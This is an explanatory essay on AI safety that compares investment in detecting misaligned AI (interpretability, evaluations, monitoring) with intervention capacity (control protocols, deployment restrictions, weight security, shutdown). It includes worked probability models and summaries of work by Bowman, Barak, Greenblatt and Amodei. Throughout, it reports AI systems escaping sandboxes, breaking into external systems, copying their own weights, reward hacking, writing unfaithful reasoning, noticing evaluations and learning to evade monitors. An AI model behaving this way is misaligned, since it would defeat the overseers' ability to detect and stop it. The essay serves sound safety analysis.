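# Detecting misaligned AI or keeping the ability to stop it: which should AI safety work put first?

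## What counts as detection and what counts as intervention

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. One of its main concerns is misalignment, which occurs when a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. People can correct a misaligned system only if they notice the problem and can then act on it. They may not notice it, they may notice but be unable to stop the system, or they may be able to stop it but not do so. With limited people, money and time, should safety work first go to noticing misalignment or to remaining able to act on it?

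Detection means finding out, early enough to make a difference, that an AI system is misaligned or acting against instructions. Intervention capacity is the technical, legal and practical ability to restrict, withdraw, retrain or shut down a system.

Most of the systems at issue run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of data to produce text and computer code. Their behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program does well at its tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. An AI agent is a system that not only answers questions but also makes plans, creates files, acts on the web and hands tasks to other agents. It does this with little or no human oversight, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone has read about them.

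Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text gives a reader some idea of how the model reached its answer, but it is not always accurate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes models that gave a logical argument for an answer they had actually taken from a hint, such as the right option always being "B".

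The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways misalignment can arise without anyone intending harm. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made models better at convincing the people who graded them but no better at being right. A model may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers taught an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In both cases the training scores looked fine, so detecting misalignment requires more than checking those scores.

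### The three methods of detection

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. For example, they might look for an internal pattern associated with deception and check whether it appears while the model gives an innocent-looking answer. The AI developer Anthropic has used interpretability to supplement its alignment tests. Casper and Mindermann say it is unclear how often the newer techniques beat simpler ones.

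An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which testers gave OpenAI's o3 model a list of unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as done. The model's chain of thought included a suspicion that it was being tested. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it can change the behaviour that testers want to measure.

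Monitoring is automated or human review of a model's actions and reasoning while it does real work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI uses automated investigators that review a model's tool actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to get round safeguards. The investigators respond to alerts from classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, which is roughly a word or part of a word. The first stage of this monitoring system is therefore applied interpretability, and it would be hard to place in a budget that kept monitoring and interpretability strictly separate.

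### The four investments in intervention

A control protocol is a set of safeguards meant to keep a model safe to use even if it is misaligned, such as by having people and a weaker, more trusted model monitor a stronger one.

Deployment restrictions limit where a model works, what it can reach and what it may do. Bengio and colleagues distinguish access, such as an internet connection, from permissions, such as the authority to run code or spend money. OpenAI tightened both across its research systems in August 2026 after an unreleased model got into external systems during internal cyber tests, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The changes included stricter sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed environment.

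Weight security covers the measures that stop weights from being stolen, leaked or copied out by the model itself. For example, a cap on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights can help because a large model's weights make a very large file. Weight security counts as intervention because a developer can shut down its own servers but not a copy running on someone else's. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied code and weights that researchers had presented as its own to new servers when it got the chance.

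Shutdown readiness means having tested systems, authority and plans to halt a model quickly. OpenAI had to halt models this way in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It paused the model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. A shutdown plan therefore also needs to cover how to bring work back safely.

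### From the first sign to a lasting stop

Getting from a problem to its remedy takes five steps: a sign appears, someone recognises it, someone with authority decides to act, the system stops, and it stays stopped.

Suppose a company has an agent clean up its software, and the agent starts collecting passwords it doesn't need for the task. This appears in a log, but nobody will act on it if the log goes unread or an engineer mistakes the entry for a bug. An engineer who understands the entry may be able to end one session but not withdraw the model from the whole company, so someone more senior has to decide. Cutting off the sessions may still not stop the agent, because it may already have used a password to start a process elsewhere, or a manager with a deadline may later turn it back on.

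Loss-of-control risks are easier to recognise when people have agreed beforehand how seriously to take each warning sign. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists behaviours to watch for, such as copying weights to external servers and bypassing shutdown mechanisms, and sorts the risk into five warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation, in which no such behaviour has appeared in research, testing or everyday use.

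*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a similar sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery for the most extreme incidents. Response has two parts, containment and threat neutralization. Containment arrests the incident by cutting off what the system runs on, such as data centres, networks or electric power. Threat neutralization then removes the danger before anyone lifts the containment. Without it, the danger could return once containment ends, because a hostile system might have left dormant copies on other machines. This is why "stays stopped" should count as a separate step.

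Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, address the same topic with a method from safety engineering. They treat the people and the AI system as a control loop in which a sensor reports on the system, a controller decides what to do, and an actuator carries out the decision. A control action can go wrong by being missing when necessary, present when unnecessary, badly timed, or held for the wrong length of time. They expect timing and duration to be especially hard, because an AI system can act much faster than the people in charge of it. Unnecessary actions are also a problem, because a detector that raises many false alarms takes up working time and people learn to ignore it. Poor detection can therefore weaken intervention even where the off switch works perfectly.

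| Step | Investments that serve it |
|---|---|
| A sign appears | Evaluations, interpretability, monitoring |
| Someone recognises it | Monitoring and interpretability, with agreed warning levels |
| Someone with authority decides | Shutdown readiness, where it settles who may order a halt |
| The system stops | Shutdown readiness, control protocols |
| It stays stopped | Weight security, deployment restrictions |

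The seven investments support the decision to intervene less than any other step. Detection can provide better evidence to the person who decides, and shutdown planning can include naming that person in advance, but none of the seven ensures that anyone will decide to intervene. Because the steps depend on one another, improving one may help little while another is failing.

### Cases that do not sort neatly

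Some safeguards both detect and intervene. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for models that work through long tasks. When it finds something suspicious, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Spotting the suspicious action is detection, and pausing the session is intervention. It makes sense to classify spending on such a system by what it improves, so a more accurate monitor counts as detection and a more dependable pause as intervention. Casper and Mindermann don't separate the two, since they define control as monitoring a system and intervening where needed.

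Still, one part can work better than the other. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of internal deployments in which the model had taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is evidence about detection, but not about what users do when a pause is justified. That decision falls to a person who wants the task finished. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have both warned of approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests for confirmation begin to approve them without looking.

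Keeping a model off the internet raises the opposite difficulty, because it involves no alarm. It is a standing restriction, a limit that applies whether or not anyone suspects anything. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues for such limits in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). It says developers and governments can set a model's deployment context, tools and permissions now, without first settling what the model is capable of or inclined to do. Standing restrictions count as intervention capacity here because they limit what a system can do, even when no one is actively intervening. They are also the clearest example of an intervention measure that still helps when detection fails completely.

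Restrictions can work even when nobody suspects the model, but somebody needs to check them for flaws, because an unnoticed flaw can make them fail. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model under development had reached the internet and hacked a third party's system because an outside testing company had set up the test environment incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the office of US Representative Ted Lieu.

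Retraining is also awkward because it can destroy the evidence that it was needed. Suppose a monitor flags bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model with a penalty for each flag. The model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses, and training favours both. Bengio and colleagues report that penalties for evading oversight can produce models whose outputs evade monitoring instead of fulfilling the intended goal. Casper and Mindermann likewise warn that training on a monitor's output can make the monitor less reliable. If the flags stop after retraining, the developer cannot tell from that monitor alone whether the model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour. Keeping some monitors out of training preserves an independent check. Shutting a model down or removing its internet access carries much less of this risk, because neither changes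 the weights.

### Why a noticed problem may go uncorrected

Intervention can fail because it is technically impossible. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may hold a copy, and ordering the developer to recall them will not work. Barrett and colleagues also consider a scenario in which a misaligned agent obeys a kill switch only when doing so does not interfere with its goals. The Singapore agenda therefore advises building shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them.

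In other cases the means to stop an AI system exist, but nobody has the authority to use them. According to Barrett and colleagues, this happens because AI development outpaces regulation, the parties cannot agree on what the limits should be, and no single actor feels responsible for setting them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them, for instance with a stop button, but it does not settle who may order an unwilling operator to do so. In the United States, lawmakers were stepping up efforts in August 2026 to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

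Finally, the people in charge may have the means and authority to stop the AI but choose not to. Stopping it costs money and may give a competitor an advantage, and the evidence of danger may be debatable. Bengio and colleagues note that companies deploying AI can face pressure to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop.

These failures call for different remedies. Engineers can build a missing off switch and legislators can create a missing legal power, but better detection can't supply either. Detection helps more when people refuse to act, because strong evidence is harder to dismiss than a vague worry. In practice, refusal and impossibility can be hard to tell apart. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control is "impossible" from those in which it is "extremely costly", and the extremely costly measures include shutting down power grids that life-support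 equipment depends on. Officials might never give that order, however clear the warning. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies in advance, so that officials would be more willing to authorise a shutdown.

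## How to compare the value of the two investments

Detection and intervention rely on each other, so where the next dollar should go depends on how good both already are. A small formula with invented figures can illustrate how.

Suppose a misaligned AI system makes dangerous attempts of some kind, such as trying to copy its weights to an outside server. Let s be the share of attempts that standing restrictions block. Let d be the chance that a person or an automatic monitor detects an unblocked attempt in time, and r the chance that the developer then manages to stop it. The chance of averting harm is

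P = s + (1 − s)dr

Restrictions alone avert harm in a share s of cases. In the remaining 1 − s, the developer has to detect the attempt and stop it, and the chance of doing both is d times r.

### Which improvement helps most

If restrictions block 20% of attempts (s = 0.2), monitors catch half of the rest (d = 0.5), and the developer can stop 90% of those caught (r = 0.9), then P = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.56.

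We can find the gain from a small improvement in one quantity by holding the other two fixed. If d rises slightly, P rises by (1 − s)r times as much, because better detection helps only with attempts that get past the restrictions and that the developer can stop. Likewise, a slight rise in r raises P by (1 − s)d times as much. A slight rise in s raises P by 1 − dr times as much, because blocking one more attempt helps only if the developer would not otherwise have caught and stopped it.

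| Improvement | Gain in P per unit | P after adding 0.1 (d = 0.5, r = 0.9) | P after adding 0.1 (d = 0.9, r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (d) | (1 − s)r | 0.632 | 0.600 |
| Response (r) | (1 − s)d | 0.600 | 0.632 |
| Restrictions (s) | 1 − dr | 0.615 | 0.615 |

An extra 0.1 raises P most when it goes to detection if the developer can stop nearly everything it notices, and when it goes to response if the developer notices nearly everything but can stop only half. The weaker of the two abilities also limits how far improving the other can raise P. With s at 0.2 and d at 0.5, a perfect ability to stop attempts would raise P only to 0.6, whereas perfect detection with r at 0.9 would raise it to 0.92.

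Improving restrictions helps much more than improving detection or response when those two are both poor. If d and r are both 0.3 and s is still 0.2, the gain per unit is 0.91 for restrictions and only 0.24 for detection or response. Detection and response each become more valuable as the other improves. Tighter restrictions make both less valuable, because a monitor doesn't need to catch an attempt that the restrictions block.

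Costs can change the ranking. Detection gives more protection per dollar than response when a percentage point of d costs less than r/d times as much as a point of r. With r at 0.9 and d at 0.5, the money should go to detection, the weaker safeguard, unless a point of d costs more than 1.8 times as much as a point of r. Costs probably also rise as a safeguard approaches perfection, which is another reason to work on the weaker one. Restrictions can stop useful work along with dangerous work, and that loss may not appear in any safety budget.

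Security engineers have used a similar product to rate the protection of nuclear sites. Matter (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter from a Sandia National Laboratories training course, multiplies the chance that guards interrupt an intruder by the chance that they then gain control. Matter rates a whole site by the path with the lowest score, whereas the formula above uses an average. This difference is important if a misaligned system can look for gaps. Suppose P is 0.9 for attempts over the internet and 0.3 for attempts through a contractor's account. The average is 0.6, but a system that knows about the contractor's account can use that route, where P is only 0.3, and further work on the internet route would not help to stop it.

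### Detection has to leave time to act

A detection counts towards d only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to halt < time to irreversible harm

Suppose an agent needs 60 minutes from its first suspicious action to finish copying data out of a company. A monitor flags it after 35 minutes, a manager takes 20 minutes to approve a halt, and the halt takes 10. The agent is stopped after 65 minutes, which is too late even though every part of the company's system worked. The company could stop it in time by approving such halts in advance, which would save 20 minutes, or by using a monitor that is 10 minutes faster. But if the agent needs only 8 minutes, neither change is enough, because the halt alone takes 10. The company would have to speed up the halt, slow the agent down or block the attempt beforehand.

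In a training example about theft, Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States works backwards from the harm. Guards need 100 seconds to respond. The thief needs 60 seconds to free the target from its tie-downs and another 50 to leave the building, cross the yard and get over the fence. An alarm when the thief starts on the tie-downs leaves 110 seconds, which is just enough. An alarm at the exit door leaves at most 50, so a sensor there cannot prevent the theft, however reliable it is. In the Sandia course, Matter calls the last useful place for an alarm the "critical detection point".

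A faster response makes some later detections useful. For example, a monitor might notice an attempt after 0 to 60 minutes, with every delay equally likely, and the harm might come at 60 minutes. If deciding and halting take a total of 30 minutes, half of the detections come early enough, so d is 0.5. Cutting those 30 minutes to 15 raises d to 0.75 without any change to the monitor. Slowing the agent has a similar effect. If a limit on outgoing data delays the harm to 90 minutes, practically every detection comes early enough, even with the 30-minute response. Anyone who credits a rise in d to monitoring alone will therefore undervalue spending on intervention.

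Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, turn the timing condition into a set of safety requirements. They applied methods from safety engineering to an imaginary but typical AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. One of the eight hazards they identify is an agent that works faster than the company can detect and intervene. They attach three requirements to it:

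- For any action that matters to safety, oversight must be able to detect and intervene faster than the agent acts.
- If oversight falls behind, the company must notice the gap, then slow the agent or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up.
- If harm has already resulted, the company must halt the agent, review everything it did during the gap, repair the damage and redesign the system before restarting it.

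Slowing the agent or holding back its work is useful because the company can do it without suspecting misalignment. It only has to know that its reviewers are behind.

The same analysis covers the case in which a safety team shuts down an agent too late. The team may have seen the problem but had to wait for approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue. Automated systems may also have used the harmful output before the shutdown, and stopping the agent would not undo that damage. In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues used, Anthropic and OpenAI described monitors that review an agent's session after it ends, so a warning could arrive when the new code was already in use. The monitor that OpenAI described in July 2026 can pause a session while it is still running, which avoids that delay. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data from any company, so they show how a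 late shutdown might happen but not how often it does.

### Safeguards that fail on the same models

The formula is safe to use for one kind of model at a time. Using averages across kinds of model can mislead, because a model that is hard to detect may also be hard to restrict and hard to stop.

Suppose half of all models are easy, with s, d and r all at 0.9, and half are hard, with all three at 0.3. Each quantity then averages 0.6.

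| Outcome | Easy models | Hard models | True average | Estimate that assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer detects an unblocked attempt and stops it | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Every safeguard fails | 0.019 | 0.637 | 0.328 | 0.22 |

Multiplying the average d by the average r gives 0.36, which underestimates the chance of both detecting and stopping an attempt, because the two steps tend to work on the same models.

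Restrictions are a backup for the whole process of detecting and stopping, so harm occurs only if both fail. On average, restrictions fail 40% of the time and the detect-then-stop process fails 55% of the time. Both fail about 33% of the time, rather than the 22% expected if their failures were independent, because they tend to fail on the same models.

Hard models account for about 97 per cent of those failures, so a safeguard that does well in tests on easy models may add very little protection. In this example, raising d by 0.1 lowers the overall failure rate by less than 0.005 if done only on the easy models, and by about 0.011 if done only on the hard ones. Raising s by 0.1 on the hard models lowers it by about 0.046. This is a strong argument for restrictions if developers can tighten them on a hard model as readily as they can improve detection.

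Software engineers ran into correlated failure in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of each. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Systems that took a majority vote among three versions were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, but that gain was smaller than multiplying the versions' failure rates would predict.

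According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, versions of a program cannot fail independently if some inputs are harder than others for every version, and the more the difficulty varies, the more likely the versions are to fail together. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, found that building the versions by different methods makes them less likely to fail together.

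AI safeguards show a similar pattern. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports tests on labelled cases, with no attacker adapting to the checks. Two AI models reviewing an agent's actions often missed the same dangerous ones, while a fixed set of rules and one AI model failed almost independently. This gives some reason to back up a monitor with a restriction instead of a second monitor. That reason may get stronger, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which different AI models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

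Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the risk depends on whether safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if they were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. They also compare seven techniques for making models aligned against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability. Three of the techniques that need the fewest resources, including training on human ratings, share almost all of their weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions over one that fails less often. Their comparison is based on argument, not experiments, and it leaves out monitoring and restrictions.

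Management decisions can also make safeguards correlated. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the same company policies set an agent's permissions, the thresholds for alerts and the requirements for human review. Under pressure to work faster, the company may grant more exceptions, drop alerts that have never caught anything and leave the number of reviewers unchanged as the work grows. Each decision can look reasonable, but together they weaken both detection and intervention. The easy-and-hard example assumes that the models that best evade monitors are also the hardest to restrict or shut down, but none of these works measured whether this is true.

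### What a warning is worth

If r is zero, the gain from better detection is also zero, because a test, like any other information, protects people only by changing decisions.

Suppose a company plans 100 AI deployments, each of which would earn $5 million. Two of them would also cause $100 million of damage each, but nobody knows which two. Going ahead with all 100 would net $300 million. A perfect test would let the company cancel the two dangerous deployments and keep the $490 million from the other 98, so the test is worth $190 million. If the company would go ahead whatever the result, the test is worth nothing. If it can cancel a dangerous deployment only half the time, the test is worth $95 million.

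Without a test, the company can avoid the damage only by cancelling every deployment, which gives up $500 million to prevent $200 million of harm. Intervention without detection has to be indiscriminate in this way, and people will resist it when most of what it stops is harmless. But suppose 20 of the 100 deployments were dangerous. Going ahead with all of them would then lose $1.5 billion overall, so cancelling everything would be better even without a test. A perfect test would still be worth $400 million, but all of that would be income from the 80 safe deployments, because cancelling everything would already prevent the harm. People who think dangerous models are common therefore have less reason to wait for better detection before restricting anything.

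Real tests also raise false alarms. If the test in the original example wrongly flagged 10 of the 98 safe deployments and the company cancelled those too, it would lose $50 million of income, and the test's value would fall from $190 million to $140 million.

Both halves of the argument have exceptions. Detecting misalignment when no one can yet intervene can still help later, for instance if the evidence persuades legislators to create the legal power to intervene. Restrictions can also be selective without detecting misalignment. For example, a developer can deny internet access only to agents whose tasks don't require it, in keeping with Apollo Research's advice on permissions.

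### A model in which misbehaviour spreads

The formula describes a single moment, but today's AI systems help build the next ones and may pass on their faults. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has published a mathematical model of this process, written mainly by David Johnston. It divides the work that AI systems do to build new ones into cooperative and uncooperative shares. Work counts as uncooperative if a thorough later audit would flag it and it tends to produce the same behaviour in successor systems.

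The uncooperative share grows in two ways. Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, at a rate Johnston puts at about 6 per cent, and uncooperative systems also reproduce their own behaviour. Developers reduce the share by finding misbehaviour and fixing it with measures such as retraining and filters. Human and cooperative AI effort improves monitoring, but growing complexity and deliberate evasion make it less complete. In the central case, developers see about half of all misbehaviour at the start and have fixed about 28 per cent. The rate of fixing comes from Anthropic's published audits, in which scores for known kinds of misbehaviour fell by half about every four months.

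In the central case, the uncooperative share rises from 5 per cent and settles at about 25 per cent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 per cent as high risk, though it calls that line somewhat arbitrary. About three times as much monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast, would keep the share below 10 per cent. Even extremely fast fixing lowers the share only to about 8 per cent, because developers can fix only problems they have already observed. A low d puts the same kind of limit on P. If the rate of fixing falls below its central value, uncooperative systems take over completely in the model.

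Tripling monitoring could cost more than fixing problems six times as fast, depending on the present budgets. If spending has to rise in proportion to effort, tripling monitoring adds twice its present budget, and fixing problems six times as fast adds five times the present budget for fixes. Monitoring is then cheaper only if its present budget is less than two and a half times the budget for fixes. EleutherAI gives no figures for either budget.

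The model also tests how useful warning signs are. Johnston ran it many times with different assumptions, and 35 per cent of the runs ended well, staying below the 10 per cent line in the long term. That share was 60 per cent among runs in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's by the time AI contributed as much as humans to building AI, and 29 per cent among runs in which it was higher. A low rate never proves safety, because every good run had a bad one that looked almost the same. But bad runs often give some warning, so EleutherAI recommends that companies and governments build the ability to respond to such signals quickly and forcefully. It considers this advice more robust than its estimate of how much extra safety spending is needed.

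EleutherAI acknowledges that many of the model's inputs are weakly supported guesses. The model treats all present misbehaviour as able to spread to later systems, which is not true today. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5 per cent. The model also leaves out the chance that developers "fix" a cooperative system by mistake, so false alarms do no harm in it.

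The model's most important limit for choosing between detection and intervention is the narrow range of responses it includes. Developers in the model can repair only misbehaviour they have seen, so the setup already favours monitoring. The model omits the advantage of standing restrictions and control protocols, which can limit harm that nobody has noticed. It also doesn't let anyone pause development when the warning signs worsen. The advice to prepare for a forceful response therefore rests on how often a warning appears, because the model never simulates the response.

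## The case for putting detection first

People who would put detection first think real developers, like those in EleutherAI's model, are held back mainly by what they can't see, and that existing methods can show them most of what they need. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, based a plan on this view in *Putting up Bumpers* (Anthropic, 2025). The title refers to the bumpers that cover the gutters of a bowling lane so that a badly aimed ball still reaches the pins. Bowman doesn't expect developers to get alignment right at first, so his plan is for them to notice when they have made a misaligned model and try again.

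### How the Bumpers plan works

The plan is for what Bowman calls early AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning systems about as good as human experts in at least some important fields. Companies will want to hand safety research to such systems, and a misaligned one could sabotage that research or hide what it is able to do. The work goes in a loop:

1. The developer takes a model that has already learned from a large body of data and fine-tunes it, which means training it further to be helpful, harmless and honest.
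2. At several points, auditors check the model with many methods at once, including interpretability and prompts that take it out of its usual role as an assistant.
3. If a warning sign appears, researchers look for its approximate cause, for example by reading training logs or testing versions of the model saved at different stages.
4. They rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change whatever seems to have caused the problem and train again.
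5. They repeat this until the audits find nothing. If the same failure keeps coming back, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment looks out of reach.
6. After release, monitoring continues, and a serious warning sends the researchers back to look for a cause.

Anthropic went through a small version of this loop with its Claude 3.7 model. It tested partly trained versions and found reward hacking on coding tasks, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. Anthropic adjusted the fine-tuning, but this only partly solved the problem, and the released model still took shortcuts that frustrated programmers.

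The plan depends on four judgements. The first is that ordinary training could produce a misaligned model, so somebody has to check. The second is that existing training methods can probably produce an aligned model, at least in good conditions, so it is worth trying again after a failure. The third is that theory won't mature soon enough to predict whether a particular attempt will work, so developers have to examine the result. The fourth is that some known technique could probably expose a model misaligned enough to do unrecoverable harm before it does that harm. An error in this last judgement would be the most dangerous, because developers would stop retraining and everyone would trust a dangerous model. If Bowman is instead wrong about training, developers would keep retraining without success, but they would know they had failed.

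### Why six imperfect methods might be enough

Bowman wouldn't rely on any single detection method, but expects that about half a dozen, each built to a high standard, would together catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early AGI system. Even if each of six methods caught only 54% of misaligned models, together they would miss only about 1%, provided their failures were independent.

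Safeguards seldom fail independently, as Knight and Leveson's software experiment showed. Bowman therefore asks for methods that are "largely" independent and wants researchers to attack them in combination. A red team would know every check in advance and try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. Success would show that the checks were inadequate, but failure would be only weak evidence of safety, because the team can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

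A model would have difficulty getting past every check. It would have to keep its intention out of both its written reasoning and its internal activity, even while researchers altered its inputs and internal states. It would also have to tell real opportunities from artificial ones. It would have to do all this with little more unwritten reasoning than models could manage in 2025, and while people regularly spot-checked its work.

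Bowman's evidence that the checks work comes partly from Anthropic's first major auditing trial, in which several independent methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary testing didn't, though Bowman calls the conditions relatively favourable. The other evidence is that, by 2025, Bowman knew of essentially no case in which a model had become misaligned without anyone intending it, in a way that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fault that no test can catch may also go unnoticed. A better guide is how often current methods catch faults that researchers have planted on purpose.

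### Barak and Greenblatt agree for different reasons

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, wrote in the blog post *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) that detection is more important than prevention. He cites Butler Lampson, a former colleague at Microsoft Research, who used to say that an alarm protects a house from burglars better than a lock does.

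Barak uses "prevention" mainly to mean training a model to refuse harmful requests. Someone determined to build a biological weapon will keep trying after a refusal and needs to get past the refusals only once, but has to go unnoticed on every request to escape detection. If each request had a 10% chance of raising a flag, independently of the others, someone who made 20 requests would escape notice only about 12% of the time. Refusals also block legitimate users. If 90% of those who ask a certain biology question have good reasons, refusing everyone turns away nine of them for every person without a good reason. A flag leads only to an investigation, so a company can raise one on weaker suspicion than it would need to refuse a request.

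This is a good argument for monitoring over refusals, but it doesn't settle whether monitoring should come before shutdown readiness or weight security. An alarm deters burglars because somebody comes when it rings. Barak assumes that somebody will likewise act on what monitoring detects, writing that the aim is to stop such people before they cause mass harm.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, agreed in a reply to the post that detection matters more, but thought misuse by ordinary customers was a tiny part of the risk from powerful AI. Greenblatt's own reason for favouring detection was that catching a scheming AI (one that secretly pursues its own aims) in the act would be useful evidence, which might change what organisations and people do. More speculatively, it might also help prevent further bad behaviour. Barak answered that changing policies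 was not the main point, and that some detection would always be necessary if most AI systems are aligned and a fraction, hopefully very small, are not.

The two reasons imply different spending priorities. If Greenblatt is right, one clear and well-documented case could be very valuable, so money should go to finding such a case and making the proof hard to dispute. Barak's reason requires constant monitoring, more like policing. Barak thinks monitoring may need more computing power than the work it checks, and wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of all computing power to go to safety.

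Barak's picture also requires that the aligned systems outmatch the misaligned ones. Another participant in the discussion doubted this because AI systems are far more alike than people are, so if alignment fails, many could be misaligned for the same reason. Someone else replied that systems from different companies would still differ. If a whole generation of models did share a fault, the systems doing the policing would have it too, and policing would fail. But catching one copy would then reveal something about all of them, which would make the evidence Greenblatt values even more useful.

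### Amodei's race between interpretability and capability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the case for one kind of detection. He argues that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. Nobody can say precisely why a model makes one choice and not another, so nobody can rule out that it will do something harmful. Opacity also hides the evidence that would settle whether the danger is real. Researchers had never caught a model thinking deceitful or power-hungry thoughts in real use, so people had only theoretical arguments, which some found compelling and others laughable. Amodei says that talking to the model doesn't settle the matter, and compares it to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

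The remedy would be something like an MRI scan that finds a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. Amodei could point to progress. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or internal patterns that match ideas a person can understand, in its Claude 3 Sonnet model. In another experiment, a red team deliberately gave a model a fault, and several other teams identified it, some using interpretability tools. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be about 3%.

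Amodei thought a dependable scan was very likely within five to ten years, but he expected extremely powerful AI as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei also supported limiting chip exports to China, partly because a lead of a year or two would let democracies wait for interpretability to mature before building the most powerful systems.

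Others who care about detection expect less from interpretability. Barak calls it neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. He thinks the real workings of a model are probably messy, so any description simple enough for people to understand will be wrong too often to rely on. He still sees a use for it in diagnosis, such as checking which of two training methods leads to more deception. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founding figures, has also become less ambitious. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability probably dead and thinks no single approach will guarantee alignment. Both views fit Bowman's plan better than Amodei's, because a plan that combines six mediocre methods can still work if one of them disappoints.

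Amodei's position has since changed. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compared AI progress to a bus that people can steer but not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Amodei also admitted in that essay that Anthropic still understands only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Interpretability is now one of four uses Amodei proposes for the extra time, along with better operations, alignment work, and more testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

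In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. Looking inside is detection and holding back is intervention, and Amodei doesn't rank the two. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads this as a belief that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

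### Testing the premises

Together, these writers argue from three premises: nobody responds to a problem they haven't noticed, evidence makes people willing to act, and fixing a known fault is less burdensome than restricting everything.

Nobody can repair a fault they haven't noticed, though a standing restriction can still limit the harm. Bowman's aim is a model that people have good reason to trust, and a restriction can't produce one. The Bumpers plan puts more weight than control research does on gathering evidence about how aligned a model is, so that the developer can add safeguards where the evidence calls for them. The case for putting detection first is therefore stronger if the goal is to hand important work to AI systems soon than if it is only to get through the next few years without a disaster.

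Greenblatt and Amodei rely heavily on the premise about political will, but Barak hardly relies on it. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak writes that governments are not preparing for AI and that it is hard to overestimate their capacity for inaction. Barak's case for detection would still hold if warnings never led any government to act, whereas much of Greenblatt's would not.

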